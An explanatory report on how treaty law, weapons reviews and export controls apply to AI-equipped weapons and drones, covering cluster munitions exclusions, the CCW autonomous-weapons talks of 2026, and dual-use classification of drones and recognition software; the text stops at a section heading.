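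A dazzler with a rangefinder can reduce its power as people come closer. This limit is an important safety feature, and an update could remove it without changing the hardware. An army that carelessly removed the limit would breach the duty of precaution. If it removed the limit to blind people at close range, the dazzler would fall under Article 1.

The more powerful lasers now entering service are weapons against drones, rockets and missiles. Britain ordered DragonFire, a 50-kilowatt-class laser, for its destroyers in November 2025, and the first installation is due in 2027. Israel's defence ministry delivered the first operational Iron Beam, a laser of about 100 kilowatts, to the army in December 2025. Neither government presents its laser as a weapon against people, so the main duty under the protocol is to take precautions to protect anyone in or near the beam.

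In July 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of pointing a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea. In November Britain accused a Russian spy ship of pointing lasers at Royal Air Force pilots near Scotland. China and Russia rejected the accusations, and neither Germany nor Britain reported permanent injuries. The protocol would not have applied in any case, because it governs armed conflict.

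No international body has found a breach since the protocol took effect in 1998, and none has the power to investigate one on its own initiative. Physics Today's *Laser blinding weapons in Iraq* (2006), summarising a Los Angeles Times article, noted that the parent convention had no compliance procedures and had not stopped the American military from developing blinding lasers. But the protocol does not forbid development, and the United States did not join it until 2009. Later in 2006 the convention's members agreed to report on their own compliance and to set up a pool of experts to advise governments that ask, but they did not create inspections.

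### How a shell gets out of the cluster munitions ban

The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 has a much wider ban than the laser protocol. Members may not use, develop, make, store or transfer cluster munitions. It defines them as conventional munitions designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. But Article 2(2)(c) excludes a munition that meets all five of these conditions:

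1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each submunition "is designed to detect and engage a single target object".
4. Each submunition has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it has not exploded.
5. Each submunition also has an electronic feature that makes it go dead, for example when its battery is exhausted for good.

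Two artillery shells already in service, the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, show how the exclusion works. Each shell releases two submunitions, weighing about 6.5 kilograms each, over the battlefield. As a submunition falls, it spins and scans the ground with infrared and other sensors. If it recognises a vehicle, it fires a metal slug through the roof. Otherwise, it is supposed to destroy itself. Both shells meet all five conditions, so Germany, France and Sweden can own them while being parties to the ban. Both shells' sensing technology predates modern neural networks, so the third condition doesn't require AI.

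The American CBU-97 bomb also uses sensors to find vehicles, but it releases 40 warheads and therefore fails the first condition. The M483A1, an older American shell with 88 simple bomblets, fails the numerical limits and has no sensors. Better recognition software could not exempt either weapon from the ban. The United States, which developed both, is not a party to the treaty.

A software update can also bring a weapon under the ban. If an army reprogrammed a BONUS submunition to explode at a fixed height without looking for a target, the shell would no longer meet the third condition. An inspector who opened the shell would still find the same hardware, including the sensors.

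### A swarm of drones from one container

Suppose a cruise missile opens over a battlefield and releases 12 armed drones of two kilograms each, all guided by neural networks. However accurate the drones are, the missile is a cluster munition because there are too many of them and each is too light.

A missile carrying eight five-kilogram drones could fall outside the ban if each drone looks for its own target vehicle and has both electronic safeguards. The safeguard that deactivates a drone could be a problem, because the convention requires the "irreversible" exhaustion of a component and a drone's flight battery can usually be recharged. The fuse would probably need a separate component that runs down permanently.

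Removing the AI from this missile could bring it back under the ban. The convention requires each *submunition* to be designed to detect a target, but if pilots steer the eight drones through cameras, the pilots detect the targets. A government could answer that a drone with a camera and a video link to its pilot is a detecting device. However, the text more easily fits a drone that finds its own target, so the version with less human control has the stronger case for being lawful under this convention. The drafters were thinking of shells that nobody could steer after firing.

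The type of target also matters. Canada's implementing act words the third condition as "a target that is a single object". A tank is plainly an object, but a soldier may not be, because the law of war regularly distinguishes between persons and objects. If an update switched the eight drones from looking for tanks to looking for soldiers, the missile might become a cluster munition. This narrower reading of the treaty's "target object" seems better than the opposing one, that it means whatever a weapon aims at, because the drafters could have written "a single target".

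The type of container also affects whether the convention applies. In June 2025 Ukraine launched more than a hundred attack drones from boxes on lorries near Russian airfields. The boxes stayed on the lorries and worked like the tubes of a rocket launcher, so they are hard to describe as munitions. A box that an aircraft drops over the target before it opens is much closer to a cluster bomb. The convention also leaves out munitions designed exclusively for air defence, so a missile that releases 20 small interceptors to hit incoming drones would be lawful. An update that let the interceptors attack vehicles on the ground would end that exemption, because the missile would no longer be designed exclusively for air defence.

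### Reasons for the exclusion and objections to it

Before negotiators met in Dublin in May 2008, a preparatory declaration had called for a treaty against cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Most of that harm occurred because the weapons scatter explosives across a wide area, and many of the explosives fail to go off, then injure people later. The conditions in Article 2(2)(c) of the resulting treaty exist "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The negotiators reasoned that a shell with two submunitions that each look for a tank does not saturate an area and leaves few duds.

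In *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved*, the demining charity Norwegian People's Aid criticises technical fixes in general. It argues that a one per cent failure rate would still leave tens of thousands of duds, and that complex self-destruct mechanisms add new risks. According to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026), American aircraft dropped around 270 million submunitions on Laos between 1964 and 1973, and roughly 30 per cent failed, leaving about 80 million unexploded. At a one per cent failure rate, about 2.7 million would have remained.

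The limit on the number of submunitions answers much of this objection for Article 2(2)(c). A thousand M483A1 shells scatter 88,000 bomblets, so a one per cent failure rate leaves 880 duds. A thousand SMArt shells release 2,000 submunitions, so even a ten per cent failure rate would leave only 200. An outsider can also count and weigh submunitions.

A stronger criticism is that a weapon can qualify for the exclusion on precision that its manufacturer only claims. The third condition requires a submunition *designed* to detect a target, with no minimum accuracy, so a network that often mistakes tractors for tanks could satisfy it. Nobody checks the claim, either. Members' annual reports under the convention cover cluster munitions, and a government that considers its weapon excluded has no reason to list it. Field experience gives some reason to doubt the electronics. In Yemen in 2015, investigators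 found warheads from the CBU-105, a guided version of the CBU-97, still attached to the canisters that should have released them.

Supporters of the exclusion can reply that a bad classifier misdirects at most nine warheads per munition, and that the general law of war still forbids indiscriminate attacks. This reply is sound for single shells but weaker for swarms, because a manufacturer could load 36 drones onto four missiles, nine on each, and have them search the same village together.

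The words "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects" might ban a weapon built to saturate an area even if it meets the five conditions. They would do so if they add a requirement of their own. If they only explain why the conditions exist, a munition that meets all five is lawful under the convention. Canada's act omits the words, which weakly supports reading them as an explanation. That reading also fits the sentence better, since the sentence goes on to define the excluded munitions by the listed "characteristics".

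### The compliance record and the conference in Laos

The convention's 112 members have a good record of compliance. Mines Action Canada (2026), summarising the campaigners' annual Cluster Munition Monitor, reports no confirmed use, production or transfer by any member since it joined. Members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, about 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions.

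Most of the harm comes from states outside the ban. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them during the period it covered, and that quadcopters in Ukraine drop bomblets removed from their original containers. These bomblets began as parts of cluster munitions, and the convention's definition includes submunitions, so a member state could not lawfully keep them for its drones.

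The clearest test of the rules among members is in Mali. Its army claimed air strikes on 15 and 17 May 2026 without naming the munitions. According to Mine Action Review's *Mali*, photographs and videos from the later strike show unexploded submunitions, and the evidence points to a Russian bomb that carries 565 of them. Mali, which had declared no stocks in its only report, rejected the allegations as unverified. Mine Action Review says Africa Corps, the Russian force fighting alongside the army, may have supplied the bombs, and argues that Mali would be responsible even if Russian personnel dropped them. Fighting in the area has prevented any independent team from verifying the reports on the ground.

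Like the mine ban, the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets members ask each other for clarification, under its Article 8. The convention's *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) recorded, in text still in brackets in July, that nobody had formally raised a compliance concern under that article during the five years under review. It also put on-time annual reports for 2026 at 49 out of 112.

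Lithuania left the convention in March 2025, before the withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty took effect. It was the first state to leave a treaty banning a whole class of weapons on humanitarian grounds. Lithuania's stated reasons, as listed by the Cluster Munition Coalition, include Russia's use of cluster munitions in Ukraine and a commitment to "advanced munitions" with better safety mechanisms and self-destruct features. Those features alone would not have met the criteria in Article 2(2)(c). If Lithuania had wanted only sensor-guided shells such as SMArt 155, it could have bought them without leaving.

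The members held their third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) reports that they agreed on a five-year action plan with stronger environmental commitments and heard allegations of new use. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026), a draft that the Laotian presidency circulated in July, said that "all cluster munitions, without exceptions, are prohibited". That wording does not cover SMArt 155 or an eight-drone missile that meets the five conditions, because the convention does not define either as a cluster munition. To narrow the exclusion by agreeing on how to interpret it, the members would have to specify what "detect" and "target object" mean for a submunition that runs trained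 software. The draft did not mention sensors or AI.

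## What to apply when no weapons treaty fits

An armed drone that chooses its own targets can fall outside every treaty that bans a particular kind of weapon. Suppose an army takes a commercial camera drone and adds a grenade release and a neural network trained to recognise soldiers. An officer marks a square kilometre on a map and launches the drone. It searches the area for twenty minutes and drops its grenade on the first person the network classifies as an enemy soldier. The treaties banning blinding lasers, poison, cluster munitions and landmines don't cover this drone, because it has no laser or poison, carries a single explosive charge, and is designed to fly rather than to be placed on or near the ground.

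The general law of war still applies. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, and the United States, though not a member, broadly accepts them as customary law.

### The rules on attacks

Under the rule of distinction, an army may attack soldiers and military objectives but not civilians. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires the attacker to treat them as one. A network produces a score, and the drone attacks when the score passes a threshold. Whoever sets that threshold, whether at 0.7 or 0.95, decides how much doubt the army will accept, and the Protocol gives no figure. The drone also may not attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A network trained only on uniforms and rifles would not distinguish these soldiers from those who are still fighting.

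Whether the drone can respect distinction depends heavily on where the army sends it. Suppose the network recognises 95 per cent of soldiers and mistakes one per cent of civilians for soldiers. If drones scanned everyone along a trench line with 200 soldiers and two civilians, they would attack about 190 soldiers and probably no civilians. In a town with 20 soldiers and 2,000 civilians, the same drones would attack about 19 soldiers and 20 civilians. On almost any reading, the attack on the town would be indiscriminate.

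Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. A network may be able to count bystanders, but the value of killing one soldier depends on the commander's plan. The officer therefore has to make the comparison at launch for every place the drone might strike in the next twenty minutes, which is feasible for an empty field but close to impossible for a town centre.

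The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Nobody can cancel the attack once a drone has lost its radio link, so limits on where and how long it can fly have to provide much of the protection for civilians that a pilot watching the video would otherwise provide.

All these rules assume that attackers can foresee how a weapon will perform, as Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues. The briefing covers software that recommends targets to people, not autonomous weapons, but its argument is stronger for a drone that drops a grenade without anyone reviewing its choices first.

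Enforcing the law after an attack is difficult because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and an officer who trusted a faulty network did not intend to hit a civilian. An officer who sent the drones into the town after reading the test results would have a much weaker defence. The state remains responsible either way, but no court is known to have tried anyone for an attack in which the weapon chose the target.

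### The weapons review

Article 36 of the Protocol requires each member to check a new weapon while it is studying, developing, buying or adopting it. The member must determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", so a review can approve a weapon for some uses only. A reviewer would normally ask four questions:

1. Does a treaty that the state has joined ban the weapon?
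2. Does the weapon by its nature cause soldiers unnecessary suffering?
3. Can the army direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects?
4. Which expected uses would be unlawful even if others are lawful?

The first two questions are easy to answer for the grenade drone, since no specific ban covers it and an ordinary grenade is a lawful weapon. The answer to the third depends on the network. The answer to the fourth should set conditions on use, for instance that units may launch the drone only over areas that civilians have left.

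The Protocol does not define "new". The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews treats a weapon as new if the reviewing state does not yet have it, even if other armies have used it for decades. The guide also covers weapons bought off the shelf and changes that alter a weapon's function. The army may have owned the camera drone and the grenade for years, but their combination with the network is new. Article 36 also applies to any new "means or method of warfare", and sending out drones to pick their own targets is a new method, so the duty applies even if the network is classed as an accessory. It also applies when a front-line workshop assembles the drone from hobby parts, though no procurement office will then ask lawyers for an opinion.

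### Evidence about software that makes statistical errors

Software for recognising targets is harder to assess than a grenade. A reviewer can set off a few dozen grenades to find out how far they throw fragments. According to Human Rights Watch, engineers find it difficult to formally prove that such software is reliable, so they rely on simulations and trials, which give only a partial picture. Engineers often cannot explain why a system produced a particular output, and data from one war may be a poor guide to another.

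By the rule of thumb for testing mines, 300 trials with civilians and no mistakes would show that the error rate is below one in 100. At a rate of one in 100, the drones would attack 20 of the town's 2,000 civilians. To show that they would attack no more than about one, testers would need about 6,000 trials without a mistake.

Those trials must also resemble the conditions of use, and an average can hide poor results in the conditions that matter. If the test set has 9,900 daylight pictures and 100 taken at dusk, a network that is right 99.9 per cent of the time by day and 80 per cent at dusk would score 99.7 per cent overall. A reviewer therefore needs separate results by light, distance, season and clothing, and for the people a network is most likely to confuse with soldiers, such as hunters, police officers and farmers carrying tools. The reviewer also needs to know the threshold and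 what the drone does when it loses its link.

Like the mine treaties, the general law of war sets no maximum error rate. Supporters of autonomous weapons often compare them with human soldiers, who also misidentify people. That comparison matters for precautions, because an army should choose the weapon expected to harm fewer civilians. It does not determine whether a weapon is lawful, since a drone could make fewer errors than a tired pilot and still hit more civilians than soldiers in a town.

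### When an update needs a fresh review

Article 36 does not mention updates. Updating the drone's radio encryption does not affect which targets it chooses, but retraining the network on a new enemy uniform changes whom it attacks. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.7 also changes whom it attacks, even though it alters one number and no code. The sensible test is therefore how an update affects the drone's targets and errors, however small the change to the software.

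Diplomats came close to agreeing on which modifications states should review. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts, which negotiates on lethal autonomous weapon systems in Geneva, called for states to review modifications with a significant impact on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The version that the group adopted in September 2026 left the matter open, so each state still decides for itself. At a preparatory meeting that month, France listed reviews of modified systems among the missing elements, and the United States said the group had lacked the time to agree on when and how such reviews should happen. Both statements are in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

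An army that retrains its network every week cannot put each version through a months-long legal review. It could approve certain kinds of change in advance, along with the tests each new version must pass, and send any other change back to the lawyers. American regulators already accept such plans for medical devices. The method fails for a drone that keeps learning in flight, because nobody has tested the version that attacks. The 2025 draft asked states to prevent systems from significantly changing their own mission parameters without human intervention. France also counted such limits among the missing elements.

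### How many states review their weapons

Researchers have generally counted about twenty or fewer states known to have a review procedure, although more than 170 states have joined the Protocol. No public register exists, so other states may conduct reviews without saying so. Published results are even rarer. The United Kingdom has published a description of its procedure but not its individual reviews, and the United States has released a few older opinions, for example on sniper ammunition. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists an Australian paper on expert meetings about reviewing autonomous weapons, but such meetings discuss methods and do not disclose the results of reviews.

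The 2025 draft only encouraged states to exchange their practices voluntarily, and allowed for national security and commercial secrets. Turkey went further in September 2026, when its delegate said for the record that nothing in the group's report should require anyone to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey, which has not joined the Protocol, added that each state would conduct reviews only to the extent of its own obligations. In another United Nations transcript from the same talks, Mexico called reviews necessary to identify in advance the conditions for using such weapons lawfully.

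The government therefore reviews a weapon it already wants, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the review has taken place. But the review is the only legal procedure that requires anyone to look at the network's test results before the drone is used in war.

### A framework treaty with room for a sixth protocol

Many governments want specific rules on autonomous weapons, and most have sought them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. The convention's rules on weapons are mostly in its five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state joins by accepting the convention and at least two protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The 128 parties include Russia, China, the United States and India.

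According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject, held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up the expert group. In 2021 the Sixth Review Conference failed to agree on new law, which Amnesty International UK attributed notably to opposition from Russia and the United States. In 2023 the parties gave the group until 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be.

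The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, even a procedural one. Their annual meeting in November 2025 was scheduled for three days, but Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that it lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. Around the same time, Australia and more than 40 other states protested in a CCW (2025) paper against attempts to exclude observers.

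A consensus requirement can also block weak rules. In 2011 the United States supported a protocol that would have restricted some cluster munitions. Many members of the 2008 treaty banning these weapons opposed the protocol because they thought it would legitimize the ones it still allowed, and it failed.

### What the draft would prohibit and restrict

The 2025 draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The grenade drone fits this description because a system still counts under the draft when an operator sets the target parameters. The draft's rules come in two tiers.

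The first tier prohibits systems that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot otherwise be used lawfully. It also prohibits using a system if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. These prohibitions add little to the law of war, which already forbids such weapons and attacks.

The second tier restricts the remaining systems and contains most of what would be new. Under it, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for instance by limiting the types of target and the area, duration and number of attacks. They should also be able to deactivate a system in time, or build in a mechanism that does so. One clause would limit these weapons to attacking "military objects". If "objects" excludes people, as it seems to in the cluster munitions ban, the clause would stop the grenade drone from attacking soldiers. But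 the restrictions use "should" where some of the prohibitions use "shall", so a government could treat them as advice.

The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The United States praised the agreed description of autonomous weapons and the paragraphs on control and human judgement.

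The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the final description depends on what a system "is capable of". The group had rejected wording based on the purpose of the design or the system's primary function. The capability test differs from those in the older treaties and suits trained software better, because an investigator would not have to prove what the makers wanted. A drone that could switch between a pilot and a network would meet it whichever mode its makers had in mind. The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a particular group that the attackers have identified themselves. The description covers a drone that an officer sends to hit any tank in a valley, but it seems to exclude one sent against a specific formation the officer has picked out.

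The September text is weak evidence of how existing law should be read. It is a consensus text, but its recommendation leaves future discussions open, and Turkey stated for the record that the text neither creates obligations nor reflects settled customary law.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the year before the Seventh Review Conference. A joint CCW (2025) paper listed 44 governments ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70, 66 of them parties to the convention. During the conference the group published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The count of 98 is somewhat looser, since Jurist, a legal news service, describes it as covering states "supporting or open to" negotiating.

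Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording then changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his paper is the most detailed public account of the meetings, which were partly closed.

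| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with all the operative parts in square brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that is presumed to be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
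| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The parties accepted the last version on 21 November. According to Jurist, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The word "elaborate" in the mandate does not by itself rule out a treaty. In 1998 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to elaborate a convention against organised crime, and the committee produced one. But that mandate named a convention, while this one names only an instrument, and any party can block its adoption as a protocol.

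The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the result could be seen as a glass half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by KSL.

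### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the September meeting that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepts that humans should control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does. The United States prefers voluntary norms and a detailed explanation of how existing rules apply. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the United States objected to the term "human control" in 2025, arguing that the law of war contains no such requirement and that states understand the phrase differently. India warned against stigmatising new technology, and Turkey opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

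States that want a treaty reply that general rules leave too much for each government to decide. Austria told the September meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. The ICRC considered an earlier version of the 2026 text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

The first tier of the draft supports the American and Russian view, because it mostly repeats existing law. The treaty's supporters have a stronger case on the questions that a weapons review leaves open. Existing law does not specify how many civilians a test must include, which updates need a fresh review or how long a drone may search by itself. A detailed non-binding text could also set these rules, but governments could ignore any they disliked.

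### Leaving the consensus forum

After the conference, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, urged dissatisfied states to take the issue to an assembly "where their voices will be heard" (*Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026). Governments took this route, outside the CCW, to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Another possible venue is the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty text by vote and has already passed several resolutions on autonomous weapons, as Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* points out.

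Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can have the UN convene a conference on a new protocol. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same manner as the convention, which was adopted by consensus in 1980. Supporters could therefore use Article 8 to get a conference, but probably not to get around the veto.

South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate but cautioned against moving to another forum, because splitting the work could deepen divisions. South Korea also warned against fragmentation, and Russia called discussion elsewhere counterproductive. They mainly argue that a treaty without the leading military powers would leave out many of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons.

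A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would bind Russia and the United States only if they joined, but the same is true of a CCW protocol. Taking part in the drafting might make those governments more willing to join, and supporters would lose that by leaving the CCW. In return, they could write a stronger text, and its duties could apply to companies in member states that supply parts and software to armies outside the treaty. Five states near Russia left the mine ban treaty when they felt threatened, and states in that position may also be reluctant to give up autonomous drones that Russia is free to use.

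## Classifying an AI-equipped product for export

An armed drone needs an export licence even if no weapons treaty covers it, and an unarmed one may need a licence too. Suppose an American company makes a four-rotor camera drone for surveyors and farmers, with an onboard neural network that recognises people, animals and vehicles. When the company receives a foreign order, it first checks whether the drone is on the military list. If it isn't, the company checks the list of *dual-use* goods, which are civilian goods with military uses. It then classifies any parts and software that it ships separately, and finally considers who the customer is and how they plan to use the goods.

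In the United States, the State Department keeps the military list, called the US Munitions List, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the dual-use list. In the European Union, each member state licenses military goods under its own law, following a common list, while Regulation 2021/821 governs dual-use goods in all of them.

### The military list

The Munitions List classifies aircraft mostly by military role, such as bombing or delivering munitions, and who or what flies them makes little difference. When it proposed clearer wording for the aircraft category, the State Department said the controls apply "whether manned, unmanned, remotely piloted, or optionally piloted". The State Department (2025) treated ground vehicles the same way, so machines that the public calls robots must meet the same criteria as any other vehicle. Adding an autopilot or a network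 that recognises cows therefore doesn't put the survey drone on the list.

The list does name a few functions that depend on software. One is the "threat-adaptive autonomous flight control system". The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* clarified that this means a system that changes an aircraft's course by itself to reduce the danger from hostile threats. Another is swarming. The aircraft category of *The United States Munitions List*, in the government's online eCFR edition, covers flight control systems that let drones interact to avoid collisions and stay together.

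Some civilian products fit that description. In a typical light show, a ground computer gives each drone its path in advance, so the drones don't interact and the entry doesn't apply. The entry does cover crop-spraying drones that exchange positions to hold a formation, even though they weren't built for war. The list also covers drones specially designed to incorporate a listed item, so a drone built around such a flight controller is listed too. The company must then register with the State Department and get its approval for nearly every export, and the department's policy is to refuse exports to China. If the company adds swarming later by sending an update to drones it has already sold abroad, the update is an export of a listed item. A company in doubt can ask the department for a formal ruling.

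The EU's common military list has no entry for swarming. It covers drones specially designed or modified for military use, so it doesn't cover a European company's vineyard-spraying drone that flies in formation. If the company retrains the drone's network to find tanks for an army, it has modified the drone for military use, even if the drone was originally designed for civilian use. The mine and laser treaties leave open whether such a modification counts.

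### The dual-use list

On either dual-use list, the company checks the drone against 9A012, the Wassenaar entry for drones designed to fly beyond the operator's sight. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) reprints the American text and relaxes the licence rules for less capable drones.

| Maximum flight time | Stable in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots)? | In the entry? | Where an American exporter needs no licence under the entry |
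|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | Either | No | Everywhere |
| 30 to 59 minutes | No | No | Everywhere |
| 30 to 59 minutes | Yes | Yes | Most Wassenaar members |
| An hour or more | Either | Yes | Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom |

For the last group, the exporter can often use a licence exception for close allies, which requires notifications and reports instead of an individual licence. The EU has no equivalent of the January 2026 change, but a general authorisation covers exports of most listed goods to a few partner countries, including the United States and Japan.

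Recognition is not a factor in these tests. A drone that flies its whole route by itself still has an operator, because a note defines the operator as the person who "initiates or commands" the flight.

AI that improves how the drone flies, however, could change its classification. Suppose the drone flies for 45 minutes but becomes unstable in gusts above 35 kilometres an hour. The company then sends out a neural flight controller, trained in simulation, that keeps it steady at 50. The drone now meets the gust test, so the company needs a licence to export it to countries it could supply without one the week before. An update that saved enough power to extend the flight time from 58 minutes to 61 would have a similar effect.

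### Parts, software and "specially designed"

The company also sells its recognition module separately, as a circuit board with a camera, a processor and the trained network. Whether a part needs a licence often depends on whether it is "specially designed" for a listed product. The arms treaties use this term without defining it, but American export law defines it in two steps.

The first step catches a product if, as a result of development, it has properties peculiarly responsible for the performance or function described in a list entry. It also catches any part or software for use in a listed product. The second step releases some of these items, including screws, washers, and any part equivalent to one in an unlisted product already in production. It also releases a part that the maker developed for both listed and unlisted products, if documents from the time of development prove it.

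If a maker of military drones orders the module, the first step catches the board, but the second releases it because the unlisted survey drone uses the same board. If the customer also wants the network retrained to recognise tanks, the retrained network is software that no survey drone uses, so nothing releases it. The company probably needs a licence to export the retrained network but not the board.

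For export law, this definition partly answers the question raised by the laser turret that learned to aim at drivers' eyes. The first step depends on what development produced, so it can cover a network that acquired a controlled function in training even if nobody intended it. The developers' knowledge matters only at the release step, and they need records to prove it. Under a note to the definition, a product stays "in production" when its maker only improves reliability or adds minor features, but a new version that changes its basic performance or capability goes back into "development". A retrained network that misses fewer cows would not return the product to "development", while one that starts recognising radar vehicles probably would. Regulation 2021/821 uses "specially designed" without defining it, so a European company has to rely on the ordinary meaning and its national authority's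 guidance.

Software also has its own entries, including one for software specially designed or modified to operate the drones in 9A012. A network that steers the drone to follow objects it has recognised arguably operates it, but one that only labels images does not.

The company can avoid exporting the software by running the network on a server in the United States. The drone sends its pictures there and gets labels back. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security has historically not treated foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export, so long as they can't download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

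### Chips and American parts inside a larger product

A company that exports a chip by itself classifies the chip. If the chip is inside a drone, an American exporter normally classifies the drone, and the chip needs no licence of its own. To prevent evasion, a general note to the EU list says that controls on a component still apply if it is the principal element of the product and could feasibly be removed or used for something else. The note would probably cover a €5,000 drone with a €4,000 controlled processor on a plug-in board. For the most powerful AI chips, the American list has parallel entries for the computers and other products that contain them, so a chip mounted in a server is still controlled. The processors in small camera drones are usually much weaker than these chips.

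American law also applies to some foreign products that contain American parts. Suppose a Brazilian company builds a $2,000 drone with $300 of controlled American parts, meaning parts that would need a licence to go to the drone's final destination. These parts make up 15 per cent of the drone's value. That is above the 10 per cent limit for embargoed destinations such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba, so the company needs an American licence to sell the drone there. The limit for other destinations is 25 per cent, so the company generally doesn't need an American licence to sell it elsewhere.

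The controlled share of a product's value can change with the destination, because a part may be controlled for one country and not for another. Suppose the $300 consists of a $150 thermal camera, which needs a licence for most countries, and $150 of American recognition software that is not on any control list. For most destinations only the camera counts, so the share is 7.5 per cent. For Iran, where even unlisted American goods generally need a licence, the software counts too, so the share is 15 per cent.

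A foreign drone with even one component from the Munitions List needs the State Department's approval before its owner can re-export it, even if the component cost five dollars. The swarming controller would trigger this requirement for any drone that carried it. Regulation 2021/821 has no rule on European content in foreign-made goods, although a national authority can attach conditions to a particular licence.

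### The customer and the use

Suppose the survey drone flies for 25 minutes and appears on neither list. The company may still need a licence because of who is buying it or why. The United States publishes lists of foreign organisations to which exporters need a licence to send even ordinary goods, and separate rules cover the armed forces and military intelligence services of certain countries. Another rule covers drones and missiles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These *catch-all controls* apply if the exporter knows of the prohibited use. Knowledge includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, so an exporter can't escape the controls by deliberately not asking. The government can also inform a company in writing that a particular sale needs a licence.

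What a customer wants the network to recognise can be strong evidence of how the drone will be used. A farm that asks for better detection of sick cattle raises no suspicion. If a distributor in a third country asks for a version trained on armoured vehicles seen from above, the exporter has good reason to think the drone will be used in a war.

The European catch-all in Article 4 of the regulation covers weapons of mass destruction and, for countries under an arms embargo, military end use, which mainly means building the goods into military products or using them to make such products. Selling plain camera drones to an embargoed army for reconnaissance fits that definition poorly, but selling them to a workshop that will fit them with grenade releases fits it well. A separate sanctions law may forbid both sales.

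Article 5 goes further than American law in one respect, because it covers unlisted cyber-surveillance goods that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The goods must be specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. A drone that openly films a demonstration is unlikely to qualify. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2024, facial-recognition software that can search stored video might qualify, depending on its design. The company could therefore need a licence to export the program that searches the footage but not the drone.

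### Large drones and a rule changed by reading

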